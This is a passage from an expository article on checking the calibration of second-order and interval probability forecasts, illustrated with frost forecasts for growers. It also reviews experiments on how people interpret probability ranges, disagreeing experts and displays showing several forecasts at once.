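If forecasts pass this test, users can rely on how they divide uncertainty between chance and ignorance. For the three frost models, the total uncertainty, measured by the Brier score, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Of this, 0.128 is the average uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the right model, and 0.032 is the variance of the models' probabilities. Higher-order calibration guarantees that both figures are correct on average over the collection, though not for any particular night. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data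 arise, whereas Bayesian methods usually offer one only if the true process is among the models considered.

Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so the practical version of the test uses several independent outcomes for each case. Two outcomes per case are enough to estimate the average and the variance, and so to check the division above. More outcomes reveal more of the distribution's shape, but the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of outcomes per case, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes.

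Such data exist when several doctors label the same scan, or when developers train a small model to imitate a larger one that they can query repeatedly. They do not exist for a patient's recovery or for frost in a field on a particular night, because each happens only once. Using two neighbouring fields on the same night would not help, because the same cold air reaches both. If frost always came to both fields or neither, the pairs would always agree, and the test would wrongly indicate that the 20% reflected only ignorance.

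### How many pairs a check needs

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, work out how much data the version with two outcomes requires. They treat a forecast as an average probability and a variance. If a frost counts as 1 and a mild night as 0, the product of two outcomes is 1 only when both are frosts, and the average of that product equals the average of the squared probability.

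Suppose 1,000 pairs of nights all have a forecast average of 20% and a variance of 0.032. The forecaster should expect about 72 double frosts. If frost comes on 20% of the nights but there are only 60 double frosts, the average squared probability is 0.06, and the variance is 0.06 − 0.2² = 0.02. The second-order calibration error is the gap in the average plus the gap in the average square, which here is 0 + 0.012. The forecaster can correct this by keeping the average at 20% and lowering the variance to 0.02.

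With 40 double frosts, the correct variance would be zero. Chance can move such counts by 6 or 8 in either direction, so 1,000 pairs are plenty to distinguish a variance of 0.032 from zero, but not enough to distinguish it confidently from 0.02.

Two forecasts rarely have exactly the same average and variance, so a service has to learn from similar ones. Without some way of linking similar forecasts, the error in the check may not shrink at all as data accumulate. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to every forecast and fit smooth curves to the outcomes. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in this setting. The rate is the same when the technique is used to check an ordinary probability, so the spread is not inherently much harder to check once the pairs exist.

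Sorting forecasts into a fixed number of groups achieves the same rate, and Ciosek and colleagues do not claim their method is faster. Their method does not require choosing the groups, but its guarantee applies only to the forecasts with noise added, so a service that relied on it would have to publish the noisy forecasts.

### A test of the spread that needs only one outcome

Checking only the calibration of the average can miss errors in a second-order forecast. Suppose a forecaster's models average a 20% chance of frost on each of 200 nights. On half of the nights the models nearly agree, and on the other half they range from 5% to 45%. Frost occurs on 10 of the nights with agreement and 30 of the nights with disagreement. That is 40 frosts in 200 nights, or 20%, so the averages look calibrated. But frost occurs on 30% of the nights when the models disagree, so a grower who protects the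 crop whenever the chance of frost exceeds 25% should have protected it on those nights.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, calls a forecaster epistemically calibrated if, among all cases with the same reported distribution, the event's frequency equals the distribution's average. One outcome per case is enough to check this because it concerns only the average. Hoarau also proposes a measure of how far a forecaster falls short of this, proves that estimates of the measure approach its true value as data accumulate, and finds that machine-learning methods that predict about equally well differ greatly on it.

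If a forecaster passes, the spread adds no information about the outcome once the user knows the average. A grower deciding about a single night can then safely ignore the spread, but passing does not show that the spread is right. Hoarau describes the property as a match between the reported variance and the average squared gap between the reported probabilities and the observed frequency. If the average is correct, any variance will match. A forecaster whose 20% forecasts are followed by frost one time in five could report a variance of 0 or 0.032 on all of them and pass either way.

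### Intervals that hold over groups of events

Intervals have no strictly proper scoring rule of the usual kind, but a service can still check whether they are calibrated. Höltgen's definition of imprecise calibration is similar to De Cooman and De Bock's condition, but it applies to any finite group of forecasts a user cares about instead of an infinite sequence. The number of events that occur in the group must lie between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds.

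Suppose a grower leaves the trees uncovered for 100 nights. A frost costs 100 on the first 60 nights, which have forecasts of 5–45%, and 200 on the last 40, when the trees are in blossom, which have forecasts of 10–20%. If the intervals are calibrated within each group, the number of frosts and the losses must lie in these ranges:

| Nights | Frosts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary nights at 5–45% | 3 to 27 | 300 to 2,700 |
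| 40 blossom nights at 10–20% | 4 to 8 | 800 to 1,600 |
| All 100 | 7 to 35 | 1,100 to 4,300 |

The grower knows the range of the total loss but not which nights will bring frost, and can choose a policy by its worst possible total. Protecting the trees every night would cost 3,000 for certain, so a cautious grower would do that.

The intervals must be calibrated within each group. Calibration only over all 100 nights together would still allow 35 frosts, and all 35 might come during blossom. The loss would then be 7,000, far outside the range.

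The same check works for a service that publishes single probabilities and allows a margin of error. With a margin of 2 percentage points, 1,000 forecasts of 20% pass if there are between 180 and 220 frosts. Höltgen suggests that the margin could shrink as the number of forecasts grows, because chance affects the observed frequency less in large groups.

Like De Cooman and De Bock's condition, this test does not discourage hedging, since "0% to 100%" always passes. Users still have to check separately how narrow the intervals are, and there is no neutral way to weigh narrowness against calibration. With single probabilities, a good score and good calibration go together, but Singh and colleagues note that they may not when forecasts are sets.

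### What a forecasting service could check

A weather service that observes one outcome each night can score its average probabilities, compare how often frost follows wide and narrow forecasts with the same average, and check its intervals in groups with similar stakes. It can also test whether users make better decisions with the richer forecast, as Allen did with repeat false alarms. Judd's betting experiment tests odds forecasts and Lawson's scorecard tests possibilistic ones, though neither is a proper scoring rule for the forecaster's doubt.

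Statements about how far an estimate will move are easier to check. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that next week's estimate will lie between 10% and 35%, the service can look at the estimate a week later. Over many such statements, it can see whether about 80% come true. But forecasters control their own later estimates, so the service should have someone else make those estimates or also score them against the weather.

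A service that has several independent outcomes for each case, such as a hospital where two doctors read every scan, can check and correct both the average and the variance of its forecasts.

A long archive makes all these checks more precise. Höltgen gives a formula for an upper limit on the share of samples of past forecasts that will be misleading. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are 20 points too high on average over a large population of nights. At most about 11% of samples of 200 of those nights would show an average error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. These results matter to users only if future nights resemble the archive. That is doubtful after the service changes its model, unless it reruns the new model on the old nights.

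The checks also require many past forecasts. A service that sorts its forecasts into ten levels of probability and two levels of spread needs 10,000 nights to get 500 in each group, or about 27 years at one place. It can pool forecasts from many places, but neighbouring places share the same weather, so each adds less information than an independent one would.

An archive can sometimes substitute for repeated outcomes if the service later finds a new way to sort the nights without looking at whether frost occurred. Suppose the archive has 3,000 nights with the forecast "5%, 10% or 45%, equally likely", which averages 20%. Years later, a better model divides them into three equal groups, and frost turns out to have occurred on about 5%, 10% and 45% of the nights in the three groups. The chance of frost then did vary from night to night about as much as the forecaster thought. If every sorting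 gives 20% in each group, the forecaster may have been wrong to doubt the 20%, or nobody may yet have found the information that separates the nights.

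## What people do when shown ranges, distributions or several forecasts

A well-checked range or distribution doesn't help users who ignore or misread it. Researchers have tested how people respond to probability ranges and to several forecasts at once, but they have measured different things. A range may change people's choices, bring those choices closer to a benchmark such as the lowest average cost, or change only how much people trust the forecaster. If growers who see "5% to 45%" protect their crops more often than growers who see "20%", the range has changed their choices, but whether it has improved them depends on how credible the models are.

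### Ranges in intelligence reports

Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) tested ranges in three studies with mock forecasts of terrorist attacks, reported in *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts*. They concluded that readers given a range noticed the ambiguity and relied less on the accompanying story. In hindsight, these readers also blamed the forecaster less and found the source more credible. Dieckmann's dissertation, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (2007), describes three experiments with similar results in more detail.

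A pilot study for the dissertation shows that readers learn little about a probability from a story. Seventeen graduate students read one-page summaries of evidence and gave the lowest and highest reasonable chance of each attack. Some gave ranges as high as 20% to 70%, while others gave 0% to 0.01%.

In the first experiment, 305 people in Oregon each read one report giving the chance of an attack as about 5% or about 20%, then rated the risk from 0 to 10. Some saw only the percentage, while others also saw a range, 1–10% for the lower estimate or 10–30% for the higher one. Among people who saw only the percentage, the average rating was 4.0 for the lower estimate and 5.1 for the higher one, a statistically significant difference. Among those who also saw a range, the averages were 4.4 and 5.1, and the difference was not statistically significant.

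In the second experiment, 87 people, mostly graduate and law students, read four reports each. One gave no probability, and the others gave best estimates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Two groups saw these as single figures, with slightly different wording for each group, and a third saw them with ranges. The table shows a typical reader's estimate of the chance after reading, calculated with a kind of average that gives little weight to extreme answers.

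| Best estimate in the report | Readers of a single figure | Readers of a range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3–6% | 22% |
| 5% | 5–8% | 13% |
| 10% | 9–10% | 24% |

When a report gave no probability, the typical answer was about 25%. A single figure brought readers close to the forecaster's best estimate, but a range left them much further away. The range around 5% ran from 1% to 10%, and readers shown it typically answered above 10%. Ordinary averages hide this difference because a minority in every group gave very high answers.

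After judging the chance of an attack, readers rated how credible and coherent they found the evidence. Each extra point on this 0–10 rating was associated with a judged chance about a fifth higher among readers who saw single figures, and about 8% higher among those who saw ranges. Dieckmann had expected ranges to strengthen this link, since they are harder to use and might make readers rely more on the story. The range group's answers also followed the stated probabilities less closely, although this difference was only borderline significant. The range may therefore have weakened the influence of the story without strengthening that of the forecast. Because the ratings came after the judgments, readers who already thought an attack likely may have rated the evidence more highly.

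The third experiment tested hindsight. Eighty-one people, mostly undergraduates, learned that a bomb had killed hundreds of people and then read a report written three weeks earlier. On a scale from 0 to 10, the range group rated the analysts' blame at 4.1 on average, against 4.8 and 5.1 in the two single-figure groups, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The range group also rated the source as more credible, at 6.6 against 5.2 and 5.8, and that difference was statistically clear.

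However, the range group gave even the report that contained no probability a credibility rating of 6.9, compared with 5.6 and 5.7 from the other two groups. The experiment cannot show whether this group happened to be more trusting or whether seeing ranges in some reports made readers trust all of them.

If ranges do reduce blame, forecasters have a reason to widen them regardless of the evidence. The scoring rules discussed earlier do little to prevent this. Participants in these experiments never had to make a decision, so the results only cover beliefs and trust.

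### How people read the inside of a range

People who see only two bounds may supply their own best estimate. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, looked for the rule they follow, using the 24-country survey by Budescu and colleagues on the IPCC's likelihood terms. Participants had given their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Smithson kept the 8,665 sets of responses that were in a logical order. In 75% of the judgments, the best estimate was within 5 percentage points of the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates. Two more complicated rules came that close in 60% and 49% of judgments, and the midpoint did best in all 25 samples. However, participants set these bounds themselves, and people might read a forecaster's bounds differently.

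Smithson points out that the rational best estimate from a range depends on how the forecaster made the range, whereas someone who follows the midpoint rule will read "5% to 45%" as 25% regardless. Suppose a model gives an event a chance of about 8%, and the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the model will fail but gives no probability for the event in that case. The overall range is then 5% to 45%. A grower with a threshold of 20% who reads the range as 25% would pay for protection even if the right figure were 8%.

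The rule that fits this kind of range matched only 49% of people's best estimates, so relying on readers to work out the best estimate from the bounds would be unwise. Printing a best estimate beside the range may not be enough either, because typical readers in the experiments with intelligence reports gave figures well above the printed estimate.

### Noticing that a forecast is vague

People may pay little attention to vagueness unless they can compare a vague forecast with a more precise one. Vinogradov and Makhlouf, in *Signaling Probabilities in Ambiguity*, ran five experiments in laboratories and online, some with monetary rewards. They analysed 1,182 responses from people who were ambiguity averse or neutral. Participants chose between Ellsberg's two urns after reading a message about the urn whose contents were unknown. One message reported that 12 earlier participants had chosen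 that urn, which gives almost no information about the chance of winning. Another reported that 12 of the 20 people who drew from it had won.

Ambiguity-averse people were more likely than ambiguity-neutral people to respond to the very vague messages. When a message conveyed a probability, the two groups responded much more alike. Vinogradov and Makhlouf suggest that people take the probability from such a message and ignore its imprecision. A record of 12 wins in 20 draws gives an estimate of 60% with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, but a reader who ignores the imprecision will remember only the 60%.

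People did respond to imprecision when they had to compare similar messages that differed in precision, though the effect was smaller and came from the ambiguity-averse group. This agrees with Fox and Tversky's finding that ambiguity aversion mostly disappears when people judge an ambiguous bet on its own.

A 2005 study by Du and Budescu, with 64 usable responses, had a similar result. According to Vinogradov and Makhlouf, participants saw financial prospects with ranges of possible values and avoided the vaguer ones more when they stood to gain than when they stood to lose. Growers face losses from frost, and ambiguity aversion is usually weaker for losses, so the result may not apply to them.

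Evidence on trust is also mixed. Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin (2015), in *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe*, note that people in some earlier studies preferred single estimates to ranges or trusted wider ranges less, while other studies found the reverse. They also surveyed 50 people from European organisations interested in seasonal forecasts, in fields such as energy, farming and water management.

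Most of these respondents said their organisations had to consider worst cases, but relatively few said they had clear guidelines on how much statistical confidence they needed before acting. An organisation without such guidelines may welcome a range but have no rule for using it. The respondents also tended to prefer formats they already knew, and earlier research had found that familiar formats are not always the best understood. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence that a format would help them decide.

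### Advisers who are vague and advisers who disagree

A range can come from one vague adviser or from two precise advisers who disagree. The difference may not matter when forecasts are represented as the sets of probabilities described earlier, but people often treat the two cases differently. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine a possible loss of €1,000 and read what two experts said about it. The students then chose between the risk and various sure losses until the researchers found one that seemed equally bad.

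The table shows the averages when the experts' estimates centred on 10%. The last column gives the definite probability that the students treated as equivalent.

| What the experts said | Equally bad certain loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both said 10% | €146 | 10% |
| Both said 0–20% | €221 | 19% |
| One said 0% and the other 20% | €102 | 6% |

If the possibilities are weighted equally, the average loss is €100 in all three cases. The students treated the vague experts almost as if both had said 20%, but treated disagreement as if the chance were below 10%. Baillon and colleagues attribute this to people giving extra weight to an adviser who sounds certain, here the one who said 0%. The same thing happened when the estimates centred on 90%, where one expert could say 100%. At 30%, 50% and 70%, the results for vague and disagreeing experts did not differ significantly.

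Baillon and colleagues repeated the experiment in Rotterdam with 63 students, two of whom they excluded. Vague experts again raised the equivalent probability for a 10% risk, this time to 16%, but the probability for disagreeing experts no longer differed significantly from 10%. The effect of vagueness therefore looks more reliable than the discount for disagreement. The students also stated their beliefs directly, and the researchers think these answers support their explanation. They warn that advisers could feign certainty to gain influence.

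Suppose two growers hear about a frost risk centred on 10%. Protecting the crop would cost the first grower 15% of the possible loss and the second 8%. If each possibility deserves equal weight, only the second should protect the crop. After hearing vague experts, growers who responded as the Paris students did would pay up to 22% of the possible loss to avoid the risk, so both would protect the crop, the first mistakenly. After hearing experts who disagreed, they would pay only about 10%, so both would choose correctly.

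Smithson summarises several studies, including this one, as showing that people prefer vague sources who agree over precise sources who conflict. Yet the Paris students would have accepted a sure loss of €221 to escape the vaguely described risk and only €102 to escape the disputed one, so the preference may not hold, at least for unlikely losses like frost. Caution is also warranted because the students received a flat fee, with no money at risk, and gave the same answer only 77% of the time when the researchers repeated some of the choices.

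### Several forecasts on one chart

Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, tested two ways of showing several forecasts at once. Participants played a Red Cross manager deciding whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so the cost-loss rule is to send blankets when the chance of freezing is at least 20%.

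Each forecast was a curve showing the chance that the temperature would fall below any given value, so the curve's height at 32°F was the chance of freezing. Differences between the curves at 32°F showed ambiguity about that chance. One display showed every curve. The other, called a p-box, showed only the outer bounds of the set and shaded the area between them.

People first made 18 decisions using a single forecast. They received feedback, and their bonuses depended on the outcomes. They then made 12 decisions using several forecasts. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to the coldest forecast, which was the worst, and how much they gave to the mildest.

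| Display | People | Average weight on the coldest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds only | 76 | 77% |
| Seven evenly spaced curves | 80 | 74% |
| 19 cold forecasts and one mild | 71 | 86% |
| 19 mild forecasts and one cold | 71 | 36% |

The first two rows come from the first experiment and differ negligibly. Both groups leaned strongly towards the worst case, though their explanations differed. Of those who saw the bounds, 32 said they mainly used the coldest forecast and 13 mentioned the average or median. Of those who saw the curves, 20 mentioned the coldest forecast and 23 the average or median.

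The second experiment kept the same bounds but changed where the curves lay between them. People now mostly followed the cluster, but they disagreed when 19 forecasts were mild and one was cold. About 39% gave the cold forecast less than a fifth of the weight, and about 31% gave it more than half. A chart showing only the bounds would have looked the same in every case, so its viewers could not have responded to the clustering.

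Suppose 19 frost models give chances between 5% and 10%, and one gives 45%. With the average weights in the table, viewers of the bounds would act as if the chance were about 36%, and viewers of the curves as if it were about 19%. If all twenty models deserve equal weight, the average is about 9%, so the curves lead to a better decision for a grower with a threshold of 30%. But the 19 may agree because they share code or assumptions, in which case a chart of all the curves would encourage viewers to mistake them for separate evidence.

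In their first experiment, Sarma and colleagues accidentally described the forecasters as "equally reliable" to one group and as "reliable" to the other. A third experiment, with 99 people, found that the wording made almost no difference. They also describe a study by Padilla and colleagues that showed people several COVID-19 forecasts on one chart. On average, viewers predicted a trend between the middle and the worst forecast, but these predictions do not show what they would have done.

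The participants were less cautious than their leaning towards the worst case suggests. With a single forecast, the average participant began sending blankets at a 31% chance of freezing, well above the best threshold of 20%. Several thought they were being careful, including one who claimed always to make the safest choice but sent blankets only when the chance reached about 40%.

The two tendencies can cancel each other out. One set of seven forecasts in the first experiment gave chances from 6% to 41%, with an average of 19%. Placing three-quarters of the weight on the coldest forecast raises the estimate to about 32%, almost exactly the 31% at which the average participant began sending blankets. So people may have made nearly the right choice on average for the wrong reason. If a better chart had persuaded them to average the forecasts but they had kept their 31% threshold, they would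 have left the alpacas uncovered too often.

### Distributions

Few experiments have shown people a whole distribution over a probability. Smithson knew of no study in which people learned that a probability was either 20% or 50%, rather than somewhere in between. The three frost probabilities would be a forecast of this kind. Allen's test of repeat false alarms used second-order distributions, but it simulated users with rules in a computer program, so it shows what a user who applied the rules exactly might gain, not what a person would do.

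The message about 12 winners in 20 draws comes closest to showing a distribution, since someone could calculate one from the record. Most people seem not to have done anything like that, so a forecaster who publishes "2 frosts in 10 similar nights" should not expect users to treat it differently from "20 in 100".

Researchers have often shown people distributions over quantities, which represent uncertainty about the outcome. In *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020), 138 people were asked to choose a ship to carry vegetables across an icy strait. A small ship cost £1,000 but could break only thin ice, and thicker ice would add £8,000 for spoiled cargo. A large ship cost £5,000. Participants saw forecasts of ice thickness in words, as separate lines, as a fan of shaded bands or as box plots. Each format was shown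 with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance that the ice would be too thick for the small ship.

The display had no significant effect on how many economically rational choices people made. Experts averaged 1.81 rational choices out of 3 and non-experts 1.67, compared with 1.5 expected from guessing. But people differed in how much uncertainty they read into each display.

This null result is weaker than it looks. Mulder and colleagues counted the large ship as the better choice only when the chance of thick ice was above 56%. But on the costs they describe, the two ships cost the same on average at 50%, since 1,000 + 0.5 × 8,000 = 5,000. For one of the three forecasts, therefore, neither ship was the better choice, and scoring it as if one were would have added noise that could hide a real difference.

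Other studies have found that information about ordinary uncertainty does improve decisions. In one, described by Mulder and colleagues, Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Their decisions were more economically rational when temperature forecasts included uncertainty, and 85% of them used this information when they had the choice. This supports giving people a probability of frost instead of just a temperature, but it does not show that they would also benefit from being told how uncertain that probability is.

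### Whether the choices were better

No experiment described here, apart from those on ordinary uncertainty, shows that a richer forecast improved anyone's decisions:

| Format | What changed | Did decisions improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Range around a best estimate | Beliefs about the chance, and perhaps trust | Not tested |
| Vague or disagreeing advisers | The certain loss people would accept | No agreed benchmark |
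| Bounds of several forecasts | People leaned towards the worst case | Not scored |
| Individual forecast curves | People leaned towards the worst case or followed a cluster | Not scored |
| Statements about evidence, disagreement and further study | Officials' willingness to act or wait | Not tested |
| Distribution over a probability | Little direct evidence | Not tested with people |
| Odds and possibilistic forecasts | No direct evidence | Not tested with people |
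| Uncertainty about a temperature | Choices about treating roads | Yes, in the road study |

To score people's choices between several forecasts, researchers must decide how likely each forecast is to be right, and so must assume how people should treat them. Sarma and colleagues therefore did not count the later decisions in their study towards participants' bonuses, though they let participants believe those decisions would count.

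The low stakes are another limitation. People who could lose real crops might study a range more closely than someone earning a few dollars online, or might fear the worst case more. At least 23 participants in the first two experiments said they were cautious because they cared about the imaginary alpacas, and only one mentioned the bonus. But the high thresholds show that caring did not always lead people to act cautiously, so their sympathy does not settle whether higher stakes would change the results.

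Some decisions with ambiguous forecasts have a right answer, as in the two-night frost example. A program could pick one of the three models at random, with equal chances, and use it to generate the weather for both nights. Hiring the frost equipment would then be the better choice, whereas it would be the worse one with the long-record forecast. Participants who saw "20%" for both forecasts could not tell the two cases apart. Those who saw the three probabilities, or a range with a best estimate, could do better if they understood that the same model generated the weather on both nights.

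The same experiment should include single nights on which protection costs 30, when participants should leave the crop uncovered under either forecast. The tendency to lean towards the worst case would help them with the two-night decision but cost them money on the single nights. A format would improve decisions if it led more people to hire the equipment when they should, without leading them to overprotect on the single nights.
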